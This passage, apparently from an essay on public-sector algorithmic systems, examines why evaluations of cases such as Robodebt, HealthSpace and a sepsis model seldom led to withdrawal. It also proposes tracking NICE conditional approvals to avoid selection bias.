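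HealthSpace and the Amsterdam model, the two systems that their owners dropped without a court case, had very few people depending on them. Where use was already wide, evaluation more often led to adjustments, such as less data in the care record or a retrained sepsis model. These changes are worthwhile, since an opt-out form protects patients who never wanted a record and a better sepsis model may save lives, but they do not change the decision to use the system.

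A substitute was available in nearly every case, including several where little changed, so having one does not guarantee that a system is withdrawn. Legal force appears only once in the table, in Robodebt, where the evidence was oldest and the owner most determined. One case cannot establish that legal force is the deciding factor, and Robodebt also had individual victims, years of press coverage and a legal service prepared to pay for a test case, any of which might have been essential.

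A deeper problem is that each case became known because somebody published an evaluation and somebody else found the result interesting. Agencies seldom announce that they corrected an AI system after an internal test, so such successes are probably missing. So are the systems that nobody has evaluated, which may be the largest group. The table therefore cannot show how often evaluation fails, only that good evidence can fail to change a decision. For Robodebt, the royal commission's documents show exactly how that happened.

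DellaVigna and his colleagues avoided this problem by following up every city trial that one organisation had run, including the forgotten ones. Researchers could do the same for AI. NICE publishes the names of the products it approves conditionally before their evidence arrives, so anyone can follow the whole group and record which ones the NHS kept, changed or dropped.
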